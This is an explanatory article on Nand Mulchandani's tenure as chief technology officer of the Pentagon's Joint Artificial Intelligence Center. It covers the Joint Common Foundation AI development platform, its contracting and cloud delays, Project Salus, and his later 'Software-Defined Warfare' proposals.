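# Nand Mulchandani at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Joint Common Foundation

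## Who is Nand Mulchandani, and what was he hired to do at the Pentagon?

Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley software executive, was the first chief technology officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the US Department of Defense set up in 2018 to speed the adoption of artificial intelligence across the department. He held the post from June 2019 to March 2022, except for four months in 2020 when he was the JAIC's acting director. During those years he argued publicly that the department built its AI one product at a time and would make much more progress with shared platforms and data. The JAIC tried to supply such a platform with the Joint Common Foundation (JCF), a cloud-based environment where any part of the department could build and test AI.

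He started out as a compiler architect at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can execute, and Mulchandani holds a patent on dynamic code generation, which produces such instructions while a program is running. He then spent two decades in start-ups. He co-founded and led Oblix, which Oracle bought, Determina, which VMware bought, and ScaleXtreme, which Citrix bought. The CIA (2022) says he also co-founded and ran OpenDNS, which Cisco later bought, but the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, credits him only with a senior role at the company. According to Federal News Network's *JAIC CTO discusses the benefits of next generation technologies*, he also spent time at the venture capital firm Accel Partners and was Citrix's vice president of market development and strategy. He has a bachelor's degree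 in computer science and mathematics from Cornell, a master's in management from Stanford's business school and a master's in public administration from Harvard.

His background is in building and selling software to large organisations, not in AI research, and his later proposals reflect that. At a Pentagon briefing in September 2020, he called AI "just tech", as the Department of Defense reported in *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020), and said the department's success depended on getting good at acquiring, deploying and operating software at scale.

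### The office he joined

The idea of a central AI office in the Pentagon goes back at least to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. On 27 June 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The department had roughly 600 AI projects at the time, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. Shanahan placed the JAIC under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and told it to establish common standards, tools, shared data and reusable technology across the department. The services and agencies kept authority over their own projects under $15 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018).

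Even above that line, the JAIC would coordinate the larger projects but not control their execution or funding, Deasy told a House subcommittee that December in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2018). It could start to ensure that they used common tools and libraries and followed the same architectural standards, partly to avoid duplication and excess cost. The JAIC therefore had a mandate to get hundreds of projects to share, but little power to make them do so.

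The JAIC's first director, Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, took charge around the start of 2019. He came from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone video, because analysts watching screens in twelve-hour shifts could not keep up with the footage. Google was Maven's first partner for this work but withdrew after its employees protested. Steve Blank, who taught a Stanford course on technology and war, summarised a talk by Shanahan in *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4*. Shanahan said the step from Maven to the JAIC came about because Robert Work, as deputy secretary of defense, had wanted to extend the same methods beyond intelligence to every mission the department had, and faster. He also said the order to set up the new office came without people, money or anywhere to work.

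The JAIC grew quickly but stayed small. It had four government employees in June 2018 and 75 by the spring of 2020, according to JAIC's *Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of briefing slides. Another slide in the set lists 150 people and $243 million for the whole office, compared with 2.1 million people and $705 billion for the department. That is one JAIC staff member for every 14,000 people in the department. In Army Sustainment's *Sustainment Transformation*, an interview, Mulchandani also described "the tiny little JAIC" as about 150 people in an organisation of two million. Shanahan put the number at 185 in June 2020, as C4ISRNET reported in *Interim director takes over Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, and a few months later he said it was two hundred, including contractors. Contractors probably explain most of the gap between 75 and the higher numbers. Shanahan also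 spoke of a $1.3 billion budget, which must cover several years if the $243 million is right.

The JAIC grouped its AI projects by field into what it called mission initiatives. It began with four: perception, which included Maven's work on surveillance imagery; predictive maintenance, starting with the Army's H-60 helicopters; disaster relief; and the detection of intruders on military networks. By July 2020 there were six. According to MeriTalk, Mulchandani told reporters they were warfighter health, joint logistics (which had taken over predictive maintenance), threat reduction and protection, joint warfighting operations, business process transformation, and joint information warfare, the newest, which included cyber operations.

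At that point, the projects were more modest than their titles suggest. Warfighter health, for example, included a model to help pathologists spot disease through an augmented-reality microscope, and another to search health records for service members who needed evaluation. JAIC staff tracked these projects from first enquiry to delivery, and in May 2020 they counted 25 leads, seven funded products and two that were ready, both as prototypes.

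### His posts, in order

Mulchandani became the JAIC's chief technology officer in June 2019, according to MeriTalk's *JAIC CTO Nand Mulchandani Steps Down*. Shanahan later called him his most important hire at the JAIC. Mulchandani told Army Sustainment that some of the first people to join had little software experience, and that about 150 people were competing for the attention of one three-star general. He reorganised the office along the lines of a software company. Military turnover was a particular difficulty for him because staff rotate out every two years, much faster than people leave a technology company.

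On 1 June 2020, with Shanahan about to retire, Mulchandani became acting director until the Senate could confirm a permanent one. Marine Corps Lt. Gen. Michael Groen became director on 1 October 2020, GovCIO Media reported in *Acting JAIC Director*, and Mulchandani went back to being chief technology officer. William Streilein of MIT Lincoln Laboratory succeeded him in that role in early March 2022, the JAIC (2022) announced. By then the Pentagon was merging the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

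The CIA named Mulchandani its first chief technology officer on 29 April 2022. He was sworn in on 21 June and left exactly three years later, according to MeriTalk (2025). Since then he has advised the CIA, joined the board of the software company Second Front Systems and taken a visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution for 2025–26.

### What an AI project had to find for itself

The 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, an Army helicopter unit, was an early customer of the JAIC. It wanted software to predict when engines would wear out and fail. Its case shows what a military AI project needed before it could produce anything.

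It first needed data, because most of the AI in question learns from examples. Developers give a program, called the model, many past cases, each labeled with the right answer, such as how many hours an engine ran before it failed or whether a patch of video contains a truck. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, automatically and many times over, until its answers match the labels. This process, called training, works only as far as new cases resemble the old ones. Shanahan gave an example from Maven, whose software did not recognize women in full-length burqas in Afghanistan because nothing in the training data looked like them. The remedy was to collect the new images, add them to the data and train the model again.

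For the helicopter engines, the JAIC's team had to fetch the data from hard drives. In other cases, Mulchandani told Army Sustainment, the Army might not own the data about its own equipment. Mechanics had also written maintenance records by hand, in inconsistent wording. The JAIC had to build one algorithm to make sense of the descriptions before it could build another to do something useful with them. He thought the second algorithm was the easier part, and that the state of the data, not a shortage of algorithms, held projects back.

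Training also takes a lot of computing power. Companies usually get this through cloud computing, renting processing and storage in a provider's data centres and paying for what they use instead of buying and running their own machines. The Pentagon had planned a single commercial cloud for the whole department, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), but VentureBeat noted in *The Pentagon's Joint AI Center wants to be like Silicon Valley* (2020) that the $10 billion contract was still in the courts in May 2020. Meanwhile, the JAIC was building on several existing government clouds and preparing to move to JEDI when it became available.

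A programmer also needs a development environment, meaning the computing resources, tools, code libraries and data used to write and test software. A code library is a collection of ready-made routines for tasks such as reading an image file or training a standard kind of model. A new engineer at a technology company would expect to find all this in place. At the Pentagon, engineers also had to consider whether anyone had cleared each tool for use.

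Security authorisation is probably the least familiar of these items to anyone from outside government. Before a system may run on the department's networks, a designated official has to review an assessment of its security and formally accept the remaining risk by granting an authority to operate. In JAIC's *Developing the Joint Common Foundation*, Denise Hodge, the JAIC's information systems security manager, described the work as a balance between accepting too much risk and refusing to accept a reasonable amount, and said she had seen good ideas die before they were fully realised. In 2020 the JAIC was still seeking an authority to operate for its own platform. A team that builds on an approved platform already has much of its security case made, but without that approval it has to make the case for the whole stack, from the servers up.

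One approval at the end of a project would not have been enough. Shanahan estimated that an AI capability would be useless within six months if it was not updated, because conditions would no longer match the data it was built on. Maven shipped its first updates after four or five months and later shipped some about every two weeks. A security review that takes months cannot keep up with that pace. This explains the interest in DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations into one continuous and largely automatic process. Every change to the code triggers tests and security checks, and a change that passes can go straight to users.

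In military usage, a new system reaches initial operating capability when people can first use it in some limited form, and full operational capability when it does everything its planners intended. The gap between the two can be large. When Groen announced that the JCF had reached initial operating capability, he said he wanted to add more services and capacity every month, according to Federal News Network.

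### The case against one-off projects

Mulchandani gave his fullest account of the problem to Blank's Stanford class in October 2020. According to Blank's paraphrase in *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War* (2020), the JAIC was building one-off products when Mulchandani arrived, which he likened to using a peashooter against a tank. The department's applications were "snowflakes", each self-contained from the screen down to the servers. Teams developed them in silos, so no central function could serve them all. He also found it perverse that the cost of building software did not fall as the department built more of it, since software is one of the few businesses where it should.

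Suppose each project spends F on its own environment (computing, tools, approvals, data preparation) and c on the application itself. The average cost of an application is F + c, however many projects the department starts. If the department instead pays S once for an environment that n projects share, the average is S/n + c, which falls as n grows. Sharing is cheaper once n is greater than S/F, so a platform that costs fifty times as much as one project's environment breaks even at fifty projects. But only projects that actually move to the platform count towards n, and data preparation may not transfer well from helicopter engines to pathology slides. Sharing looks favourable with 600 projects in the department, but it is less certain to save money because the office could not compel any of them to join.

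His account is an executive's description, and it gives no figures for how many projects had built their own environments or what they had spent. Others had made the same diagnosis before he arrived. Deasy said in December 2018 that one of the JAIC's purposes was to avoid duplication. Shanahan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, repeated this to a Senate subcommittee the following March, in wording so similar that the two statements are best treated as one. Both also described a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools and cloud services, which the JAIC's early projects would help to build piece by piece. The idea of a shared platform therefore predated Mulchandani, who added a commercial argument about cost and scale and his experience of running companies that operated on that principle.

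He also saw a gap in the official plans. He told the class that someone would run the JEDI cloud, but nobody in the department was responsible for running shared application services on top of it, meaning the mapping, logistics and targeting functions that many programs could use. He called this the biggest problem. The JAIC could not do this either, he said, because it was not an operational software organisation. It could, however, build a place for others to develop AI, and by that autumn the JCF was among its largest mandates.

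## What was the Joint Common Foundation, and how was it meant to work?

The JAIC wanted any team in the department to be able to log in to the Joint Common Foundation (JCF) and find computing power, approved software tools, and data and models that other teams had shared. A defence official described the plan early on as "basically platform-as-a-service", according to Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities*. In platform-as-a-service, a provider runs the servers, operating systems and development tools, and the customer supplies the code and data.

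### The layers of the platform

The JCF ran on clouds operated by other organisations. By September 2020 it was using the Air Force's Cloud One, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's CIO shop teams with armed services* (2020). The original plan was to run it inside JEDI, the department-wide cloud, which was then held up in court. Cloud One gives the owners of military applications secure access to several vendors' clouds. It is still in use, and Collins (2025) reported a new order for Cloud One services worth up to $454.9 million.

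The next layer was the DevSecOps tooling, the programs that store each version of the code, build it, test it, scan it for security flaws and release it. The JAIC worked on this layer with Platform One, an Air Force team that sets up ready-made DevSecOps environments for military programs. Platform One helped the JAIC establish its working practices, according to FedScoop's *With $106M contract, JAIC takes major step building central AI platform*. By the end of July 2020, the department had also approved Platform One as a DevSecOps service for all its components, as C4ISRNET's *Pentagon CIO provides updates on several IT initiatives* (2020) reported. A team that only wanted somewhere to write and release software could then go straight to Platform One, so the JCF's distinctive contribution had to be the material specific to AI.

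That material included software. At an industry event in autumn 2020, Mulchandani said anybody in the department would have access to code repositories, libraries and toolkits that the JAIC had already secured, according to GovCIO Media. A repository is a shared store of code with a record of every change. The JAIC planned to include open-source and commercial products.

The other part was data and trained models. Denise Hodge, the JAIC's security manager, told the JAIC in an interview that the team was designing the JCF so that incoming data would be secure, consistently formatted, categorized and easy for others to reuse. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and technology advice for federal agencies, helped develop a catalogue of the JCF's data, according to GSA (2020). The JAIC also drafted a request for contractors to supply the JCF's libraries with datasets,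 models and source code, according to ExecutiveBiz's *JAIC Posts Draft RFP for AI Dataset Support Services*. The JAIC apparently did not expect users to fill the libraries by themselves.

Developers also have to test a model on cases it did not see in training. In February 2022 the JAIC announced a contract for testing services that would support the JCF as the central platform for this testing and for preparing the data it required. That was almost a year after the platform's official launch, so the testing services seem to have come late.

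Security authorisation applied to every layer. Hodge's strategy had four parts: securing the infrastructure, checking incoming data, monitoring the system continuously, and "ongoing authorization", in which officials keep an approval under review as the system changes instead of starting again with each new version. She also wanted the JCF to speed up security assessments of the AI products that teams built on it. In August 2020 the platform was running on a cloud with only provisional authorisation, and one of Deloitte's first tasks as the new main contractor was to deliver a set of tools that could pass the department's review.

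According to JAIC's *Joint Common Foundation (JCF)*, users joined by registering on a web portal, and a JAIC staff member then contacted them to define the project and help with setup. Direct access to the portal required a military identity card and a connection to the department's unclassified network. Users brought a problem, people who understood it and usually some data, and received a secure virtual workspace, the shared tools and libraries, and a helpdesk.

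This fell short of the original ambition. According to Breaking Defense's *Deloitte Wins $106M JAIC Contract To Build AI Toolkit*, Shanahan told reporters in 2019 that he wanted somebody on a battlefield in Afghanistan to be able to open the JCF and build an app in real time. Personal help probably suited beginners better than an empty workspace would have, but an office of about 200 people could not have given it to many teams at once.

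### Repeatable patterns

*Military Cloud for Creating Artificial Intelligence Takes Shape*, a Bloomberg Government report by Tritten, quoted Mulchandani at a Pentagon briefing in September 2020 saying that the JCF would run on top of JEDI and other clouds and was "not a cloud platform" itself. He did not envision "a monolithic central system" that everyone would have to use. Because the platform was separate from the cloud beneath it, the JAIC could change clouds without abandoning the whole project.

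Mulchandani's colleagues put more emphasis than he did on bringing people onto one platform. Col. Sang Han, who ran the JAIC's infrastructure, complained to FedScoop of "a bunch of disparate AI and ML development environments" and said the goal was to unify the department's AI work in one. Shanahan hoped the JCF would give people a reason to leave the custom-built systems they had set up, mostly in research labs. The two views are compatible if the JCF was one good option among several. Groen, who succeeded Mulchandani as head of the JAIC, later talked of linking the JCF to the services' own platforms in a "fabric of platforms", according to Janes. That was closer to Mulchandani's version and more realistic than a single environment, given the JAIC's limited powers.

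Mulchandani wanted sharing to produce "repeatable patterns". The JAIC was building roughly 32 products in six fields at the time, and he thought many of them would need the same solutions. For example, finding trucks and finding wildfires in aerial video both require software that marks objects in video frames, so a team working on fires could adapt the training code, the labelling tools and perhaps the model that another team had made for trucks. Predicting engine failures has less in common with either task. Sharing works best where there are several projects of the same kind.

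### The argument that data is the department's most valuable property

Mulchandani told the same industry event that techniques for handling numbers, text, images and video were becoming commodities, available in much the same form from many suppliers, and that the real value was in the data. The department was starting to store and label its data and to train its own systems on them, and he said this "becomes our most valuable IP" (intellectual property).

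The reasoning is that an advantage has to come from something rivals cannot easily obtain, such as years of maintenance records for American helicopters, rather than from code libraries they can download too. The department should therefore spend less effort on inventing algorithms and more on collecting, labelling and sharing its data. Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, agreed that data was the main obstacle. In Defense Writers Group's *DWG with the Hon. Dana Deasy* (2020), he said that people often told him the department had lots of data. He replied that much of it was hard to get at, came in different formats and classifications, and might have been created for some other purpose.

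To test the argument, the table goes through the steps of a project like the JAIC's engine-failure work for the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment and shows where a platform like the JCF would help. The example is illustrative because there is no evidence that the JAIC built this model on the JCF. The work probably began elsewhere, since the JCF was still an early prototype in September 2020, when the Department of Defense reported that a JAIC product was already helping Special Operations Command predict engine failures.

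| Step | What a shared platform changes |
|---|---|
| Get the right to use the data | Nothing. If the Army does not own the data, it still has to negotiate for them. |
| Copy the data from hard drives | Someone still has to do this, but only once, and there is a secure place to put the data. |
| Make sense of handwritten maintenance notes | The first team still has to write the software. Later teams with similar notes can start from it. |
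| Label past cases, such as which engines failed and when | People who know the engines still have to do this. Others can reuse the labels if they have the same question. |
| Set up computing, tools and code libraries | The platform removes nearly all of this work. |
| Train and test the model | The platform supplies computing power and testing tools. The regiment still has to decide how many false alarms and missed failures it can accept. |
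| Get security approval | The review is shorter, because officials have already approved the platform underneath. |
| Give mechanics the predictions and keep the model up to date | The platform can automate the updates. Someone still has to collect new engine data, and mechanics have to act on the results. |

On a first project, the platform mostly removes the technical set-up, but the team still has to do the data work. The platform saves data work on the second or third project of the same kind, when a team can reuse the software that reads maintenance notes.

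The example supports Mulchandani's claim that the prediction algorithm was the easier part. It also shows two limits to calling the data the department's most valuable property. First, where the Army does not own the data, a better platform cannot change that. Mulchandani told Army Sustainment that the department was trying to deal with ownership earlier, when it buys equipment. Second, the raw records had little value until somebody had cleaned and labelled them for a particular question, so much of the value he described comes from that work.

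### The Deloitte contract

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's shared networks and buys much of its technology, managed the search for a contractor. It wanted help with a "hybrid and multi-cloud" platform for developing and running AI, HSToday reported. Deloitte Consulting won against three other bidders. The department announced the award on 12 August 2020, and work was due to begin five days later, Eversden reported for C4ISRNET.

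The contract's full value was $106,352,518 over four years, according to AFCEA's *Deloitte to Build Development Environment for Artificial Intelligence for DOD's JAIC*. Only the first year, worth about $31 million, was firm. The remaining $75 million or so depended on three one-year options running to August 2024. Tritten put the contract at $80 million without a breakdown. That figure matches neither the total nor the options, and the detailed amount in the announcement is better to use.

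As "prime integrator", Deloitte was there more to combine other companies' products into a working system than to invent its own. It had to assemble the commercial, open-source and government tools, run and defend the platform, bring in new vendors quickly and get everything through security review. According to the JAIC (2020), the platform would cover every step from bringing in data, through training, to releasing finished software. It would also include a marketplace where teams could exchange data, models and good practice. Donald Bitner, the JCF's chief of strategy, told FedScoop he had wanted "a single belly button", military slang for one point of contact responsible for everything.

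Whether $106 million was good value depends on what projects would otherwise have spent. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer, estimated that a program would need about $12.5 million and a year to build its own DevSecOps environment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Nicolas Chaillan on Pentagon's Platform One*. At that price, the full contract would pay for itself once nine projects used the JCF instead of building their own. If the typical project would have spent only $1 million, it would take 107 projects.

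The true figure is probably well above nine. Chaillan was describing larger teams, and he was promoting Platform One, which could save them the same money. The contract price also leaves out the JAIC's own staff. On the other hand, no DevSecOps environment comes with shared military data, and this calculation does not count what a project would gain by saving months of data preparation.

### When did it launch?

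The dates given for the JCF conflict. In August 2019 Shanahan told reporters that the JAIC was building "Version 0.5" of the JCF as a minimum viable product, the simplest version people can use. The JAIC expected to deliver the platform within six months, according to Defense Daily's *DoD's Joint AI Center to Deliver New Common Platform Within Six Months*. One JAIC post puts initial operating capability at the end of 2019, which would have been on schedule.

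Later accounts describe a much less finished platform. In February 2020, advisers from the General Services Administration were preparing to look for gaps in the JCF's design, according to JAIC's *GSA Centers of Excellence to Support Development, Rollout of the JCF*. That September, Mulchandani called it an "early prototype". Munoz (2020), in *Pentagon fields early version of advanced AI development platform*, reported that the JAIC had given "early access" versions to internal customers and was moving its own projects to the platform. In October, the GSA said the JCF was still "working towards" environments for development and testing. Groen expected it to begin offering simple services in 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen*, and in March 2021 he announced that it had reached initial operating capability.

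The dates probably differ because there were two systems. Before Deloitte arrived, the JAIC's engineers offered some initial tools in what they called the "JCF-Provisional environment", and the 2019 date may refer to that. Groen's announcement was about the platform for the whole department, so March 2021 is the more meaningful date. That was about a year later than the JAIC had promised in August 2019.

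The platform was still basic at launch. Groen said in Breaking Defense's *JAIC's AI Development Platform 'Up And Running'* that it could host data and algorithms and had some data science tools that let developers try things out and send comments to the JAIC. Federal News Network described the JCF at launch as a DevSecOps platform, but on Groen's account the DevSecOps features would follow "in the coming months". The previous summer, Bitner had aimed for full operational capability for unclassified data within a year, or by about August 2021.

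### What JEDI's delay and cancellation did to the plan

The JAIC had counted on JEDI from the start. In August 2019, Shanahan said that without a cloud for the whole department, "there is no AI at scale" (SiliconANGLE, 2019). The department awarded JEDI to Microsoft that October. Amazon challenged the decision, and in February 2020 a federal judge stopped the work.

The JAIC was due to be one of JEDI's first users. Shanahan said in May 2020 that JEDI's delay had "set us back", according to FCW's *JEDI delay slows DOD's AI push* (2020). Project Salus, the JAIC's effort to predict shortages during the pandemic, should have run on the JCF but had to use another platform. The JCF went ahead without JEDI, but with delays and extra moves. The JAIC planned to host it temporarily at Hanscom Air Force Base and then move it to Cloud One, with Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial clouds also in use.

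Some of the capabilities JEDI was meant to provide were harder to replace. Deasy said in September 2020 that the department still had no shared cloud for troops in the field, and that JEDI's designers had specifically meant it to bring together data of different classifications. Shanahan had wanted to send updated algorithms around the world in minutes instead of months. His hypothetical user in Afghanistan would have depended on these capabilities far more than an analyst with an office computer.

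The delay also encouraged the fragmentation that the JCF was supposed to reduce. Deasy's staff were helping teams with urgent needs find other clouds in the meantime. He accepted that this would leave "a lot of different solutions in different environments" for the department to sort out later. Teams that settled elsewhere had less reason to move to a shared platform once it was ready.

JEDI was only one cause of the JCF's delay. The JAIC did not hire its main contractor until August 2020, after it had already turned to other clouds, and it still had design and security work to finish. It also seems to have learned not to depend on one provider. It later asked companies how to improve a new part of the JCF, a system for automating AI development that it called "JCF Cloud Neutral", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's JAIC Releases RFI For Opportunities To Enhance Automated AI Workflow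 Platform*.

The department cancelled JEDI in July 2021, four months after the JCF's launch. It planned instead to buy from several vendors through a new program, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and hoped to award the contracts by April 2022, according to Lopez in *DOD aims for new enterprise-wide cloud by 2022*. The department announced the awards in December 2022, when the JAIC no longer existed.

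## Which commercial software practices did he want the Pentagon to adopt?

Mulchandani wanted the JAIC to organise its staff, choose its projects and release its software as a technology company would, and he hoped the rest of the Pentagon would do the same. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI hub looks to be the world's best software company* (2020), he pictured service members writing a short program for one task, quickly getting permission to run it and throwing it away afterwards. At Stanford that October, according to Blank's paraphrase, he described a team at a remote base writing 30 lines of code that drew on shared mapping, logistics and targeting services, then using the result for a month.

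### Reorganising the JAIC

When Mulchandani arrived, everybody at the JAIC reported to Shanahan. Mulchandani told Army Sustainment that technology companies, contrary to what many people assume, tend to be specialised and hierarchical, but that even the most junior engineer knows what the company is doing and what problems it faces. He therefore split the JAIC into divisions with distinct jobs and created roles for product managers and product owners.

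A product needs somebody to keep improving it for as long as people use it, unlike a project, whose team can disband after delivery. The JAIC's product managers found out what users needed, specified what the software should do and worked with the engineers who built it. In May 2020 Mulchandani told VentureBeat that no other organisation in the Pentagon had product managers and developed AI in this way.

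The JAIC finished the restructuring in March 2020. It borrowed methods from venture capital to choose its projects, since venture capitalists are used to backing early-stage technology. To find users, it set up a "missions team" modelled on the sales teams of companies that sell software to large organisations. A one-star officer led the team, and six colonels and Navy captains each ran one field. Mulchandani told them to look for needs that several commands shared, so that the JAIC could build one product and "sell" it to all of them. The officers knew their customers' work. Capt. Hassan Tetteh, for example, who led warfighter health, was a practising cardiac surgeon. In its briefing slides, the JAIC (2020) told its product staff to develop "platforms, not apps" and made it a rule that every deliverable should be a repeatable product.

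A sales team also needs to know its market, and the JAIC was weaker at this. In July 2020 the department's inspector general found that the JAIC needed a process for tracking AI projects elsewhere in the department. Mulchandani conceded to C4ISRNET that relations with other parts of the department were "a little haphazard". He said they were improving, partly because each component now had to have a chief data officer. Without a reliable list of projects, though, his officers could spot shared needs only among the people they happened to meet.

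### Start a prototype, then hand it over

The JAIC was too small to run everything it built. Mulchandani told National Defense, a trade magazine, that its job was "getting a spark going or getting a prototype" and then handing the product to a customer to expand. In the magazine's full interview, Tadjdeh's *Q&A with Joint AI Center Chief Technology Officer*, he said the JAIC judged its products by whether customers adopted them, and stressed that it delivered products and did not do research.

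His best example was the engine model for Special Operations Command. He said that it was fully operational by October 2020 and that commanders could take a helicopter out of service when the model forecast a failure. In some cases they had then found a part that was about to fail. He did not say how many false alarms the model had raised or how many failures it had missed, so the example doesn't show how accurate it was.

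Adoption is a convincing test for a company because its customers pay and can go elsewhere. The JAIC itself invested in its early products, so a command risked much less by trying one. A better test would be whether the command later paid to keep the product running.

In *Software-defined warfare* (2022), Mulchandani and Shanahan wrote that the Defense Department's monopoly on fighting the nation's wars protects it from start-ups that might otherwise replace it. They blamed the monopoly for many of the department's failures to adopt new technology, but argued that the department still has to compete with foreign militaries. That competition gives it a good reason to change. It is a poor substitute for customers, though, because a company can learn within months that its product is failing, while a military may not find out until there is a war.

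### Project Salus

In late March 2020, the JAIC began working on Project Salus, its pandemic supply tool, with US Northern Command and the National Guard Bureau, which were both supporting the federal emergency response. Mulchandani said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots* (2020) that both organisations already had software for mapping and allocating resources, but that it could not make predictions.

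The team first tracked ventilators, masks and other medical supplies, then food. It combined public information, such as census data, with retailers' records of what had left the shelves and when. Mulchandani said it examined buying trends rather than any individual's purchases. Salus could make forecasts for the whole country, a single zip code or sometimes one shop, and it sent the results to the systems officers already used. By late May it had 40 models.

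Mulchandani's team showed the officers a first version after seven or eight days. The officers were puzzled by how "half-baked" it seemed, he told VentureBeat, and he had to explain that this was normal. Within a couple of weeks the officers had a version with the core functions but an unattractive interface, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI tool for battling coronavirus hold lessons for war* (2020). They told the team what worked and what did not, and the team revised it. VentureBeat reported that going from idea to working prototype took two months.

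Mulchandani later called this "concept-to-code". He said the usual alternative was to spend a year over-specifying a product before anyone could try it. On Salus, the product managers, lawyers, policy staff, testers and mission officers worked together. Col. Brad Boyd, who led the JAIC's warfighting work, also concluded that a tool had to help the commander directly and not only the commander's staff. A commander who saw that automation had freed people for other work would value it.

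Salus is good evidence that the reorganised JAIC could work fast. It is weaker evidence that the product was good, because neither Mulchandani nor Boyd gave C4ISRNET any figures for the accuracy of its forecasts. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since there was an emergency and much of the data was public or available from companies. The JCF was not ready, so the team had to build out a development environment as it went, according to JAIC. A well-organised team could therefore manage without the shared platform, but it repeated some of the work the platform was supposed to save.

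The handover is harder to judge. On 20 May 2020, the JAIC's Nathaniel Bastian said the centre was looking for organisations to take over Salus and hoped to settle on them by 1 June. FCW's *Pentagon looks to expand JAIC's supply chain pilot* (2020) named none that had agreed. The Department of Defense reported that Northern Command was using JAIC products to predict supply problems that September, so the first customer had adopted the idea. Mulchandani had hoped for much wider use, saying in April that Salus could become the supply and logistics platform for all the services, which would "just plug in different datasets". This was probably too optimistic. The software for combining data might transfer easily, but a model trained on grocery sales would need retraining, and perhaps a new design, before it could predict demand for tank parts.

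### Buying from small firms, and from Google

A team that releases software in weeks also needs to buy quickly. In 2020 the JAIC had no authority to sign its own contracts, so it bought through other agencies while Congress considered changing this. Small companies had a harder time selling to the Pentagon than established suppliers, who already knew everyone involved. Chris Lynch, who founded the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and then a company that sold to the department, told Blank's class how difficult it was to find a customer with a budget. That customer then had to find a contracting office to make the purchase.

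Mulchandani wanted anyone in the department to be able to use Tradewind, a new purchasing route. He said it would let small firms deal with the JAIC "in a very low overhead way" (quoted in Edwards, 2020, *Nand Mulchandani on JAIC's Acquisition Approach, Joint Warfighting Initiative*). In January 2021, the JAIC and an Army contracting office hired the Indiana Innovation Institute to set up and manage Tradewind (JAIC, 2021). They used an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract that avoids many of the normal purchasing rules. Tradewind could simplify contracts and help firms meet buyers, but it could not give interested customers the money to buy.

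At an event in 2022, Mulchandani also said the Pentagon should again employ experts who could buy, deploy or build technology themselves, instead of "outsourcing all of this intelligence out to the vendors", according to Defense One's *DOD Must Put Software at the Core of Its Operations, Report Says*.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had raised doubts about whether large technology companies would work with the military at all. In July 2020, Mulchandani said the JAIC had contracts with all the major technology and AI companies, including Google (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon AI Gains 'Overwhelming Support' From Tech Firms*, 2020). That October, he told Tadjdeh that the relationship with industry "was never a problem to begin with".

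This is hard to accept after Maven. The contracts show that Google's management was willing to work with the JAIC. But the only field he named for its work was health, which is little evidence of whether its employees would have accepted another project like Maven. The question mattered more as the JAIC turned to combat. It was already spending more on joint warfighting than on all its other mission initiatives combined, and in 2020 it gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $800 million to support that work. Mulchandani said Booz Allen would mostly help to find and assemble other companies' AI, much as Deloitte was to do for the JCF.

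### "Software-Defined Warfare"

Mulchandani and Shanahan set out their views most fully in *Software-Defined Warfare*, published in September 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They took the term "software-defined" from data centres, where engineers moved control from many separate machines into central software that could manage them as one system. They wanted the Pentagon to connect its sensors, weapons and supply systems in a similar way. Four of their proposals directly concern shared infrastructure.

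They wanted a platform layer between the data and the applications. The platform would collect, clean and combine the data so that developers could concentrate on what their applications were meant to do. If 20 applications each need data from the same ten systems, linking them directly takes 200 connections, while linking each system and application to a platform takes 30. Mulchandani and Shanahan expected the lower cost to encourage many small applications that would otherwise be too expensive to justify. This extends the argument for the JCF from developing AI to running military operations.

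They also wanted the department to own the interfaces. An application programming interface (API) is a documented set of commands that one program can use to request data or actions from another. Under the CSIS proposal, any company that built a platform would have to publish its APIs and let other companies use them free of charge. Rival firms could then build competing applications, and the department could replace one without losing its data. They thought older weapons could be connected too, and that even an API that only reported a vehicle's status and supplies would be an improvement. Open interfaces would reduce lock-in but probably not end it, since replacing the company that runs the platform could still be slow and expensive.

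A third proposal was to keep retraining AI after it entered service. Mulchandani and Shanahan gave the example of a drone that the department uses around the world. Software trained on the muddy or snowy fields of Eastern Europe may do badly over the open water and scattered islands of the South China Sea, so each region may need its own version. Retraining requires data from the field, and getting it back often still meant shipping hard drives across the country. Apart from Maven and the JAIC, they knew of few cases in which the department continuously updated AI in the field.

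Finally, they wanted to connect development environments to the equipment that would run the software. The department had many places to write code but no simple way to move it onto a drone, vehicle or ship. They recommended containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run predictably on different machines. Manufacturers would have to design new equipment to accept them. Shanahan said at the launch that AI added to old systems at the JAIC had worked, but not nearly as well as if the designers had planned for it from the start.

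Each service already ran its own infrastructure, so Mulchandani and Shanahan proposed dividing the problem by service first. The department would build a core and connect more systems to it over time, so it would not need one enormous system. This was consistent with what Mulchandani had said about the JCF, and more practical than rebuilding everything at once.

### Testing software that can kill people

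Mulchandani said the first version of Salus "barely works". Releasing software in that state is a reasonable way to develop a planning tool, since a bad forecast from Salus might send food to the wrong town. It is dangerous for a weapon, because a bad update could kill the people using it or people it should never have targeted.

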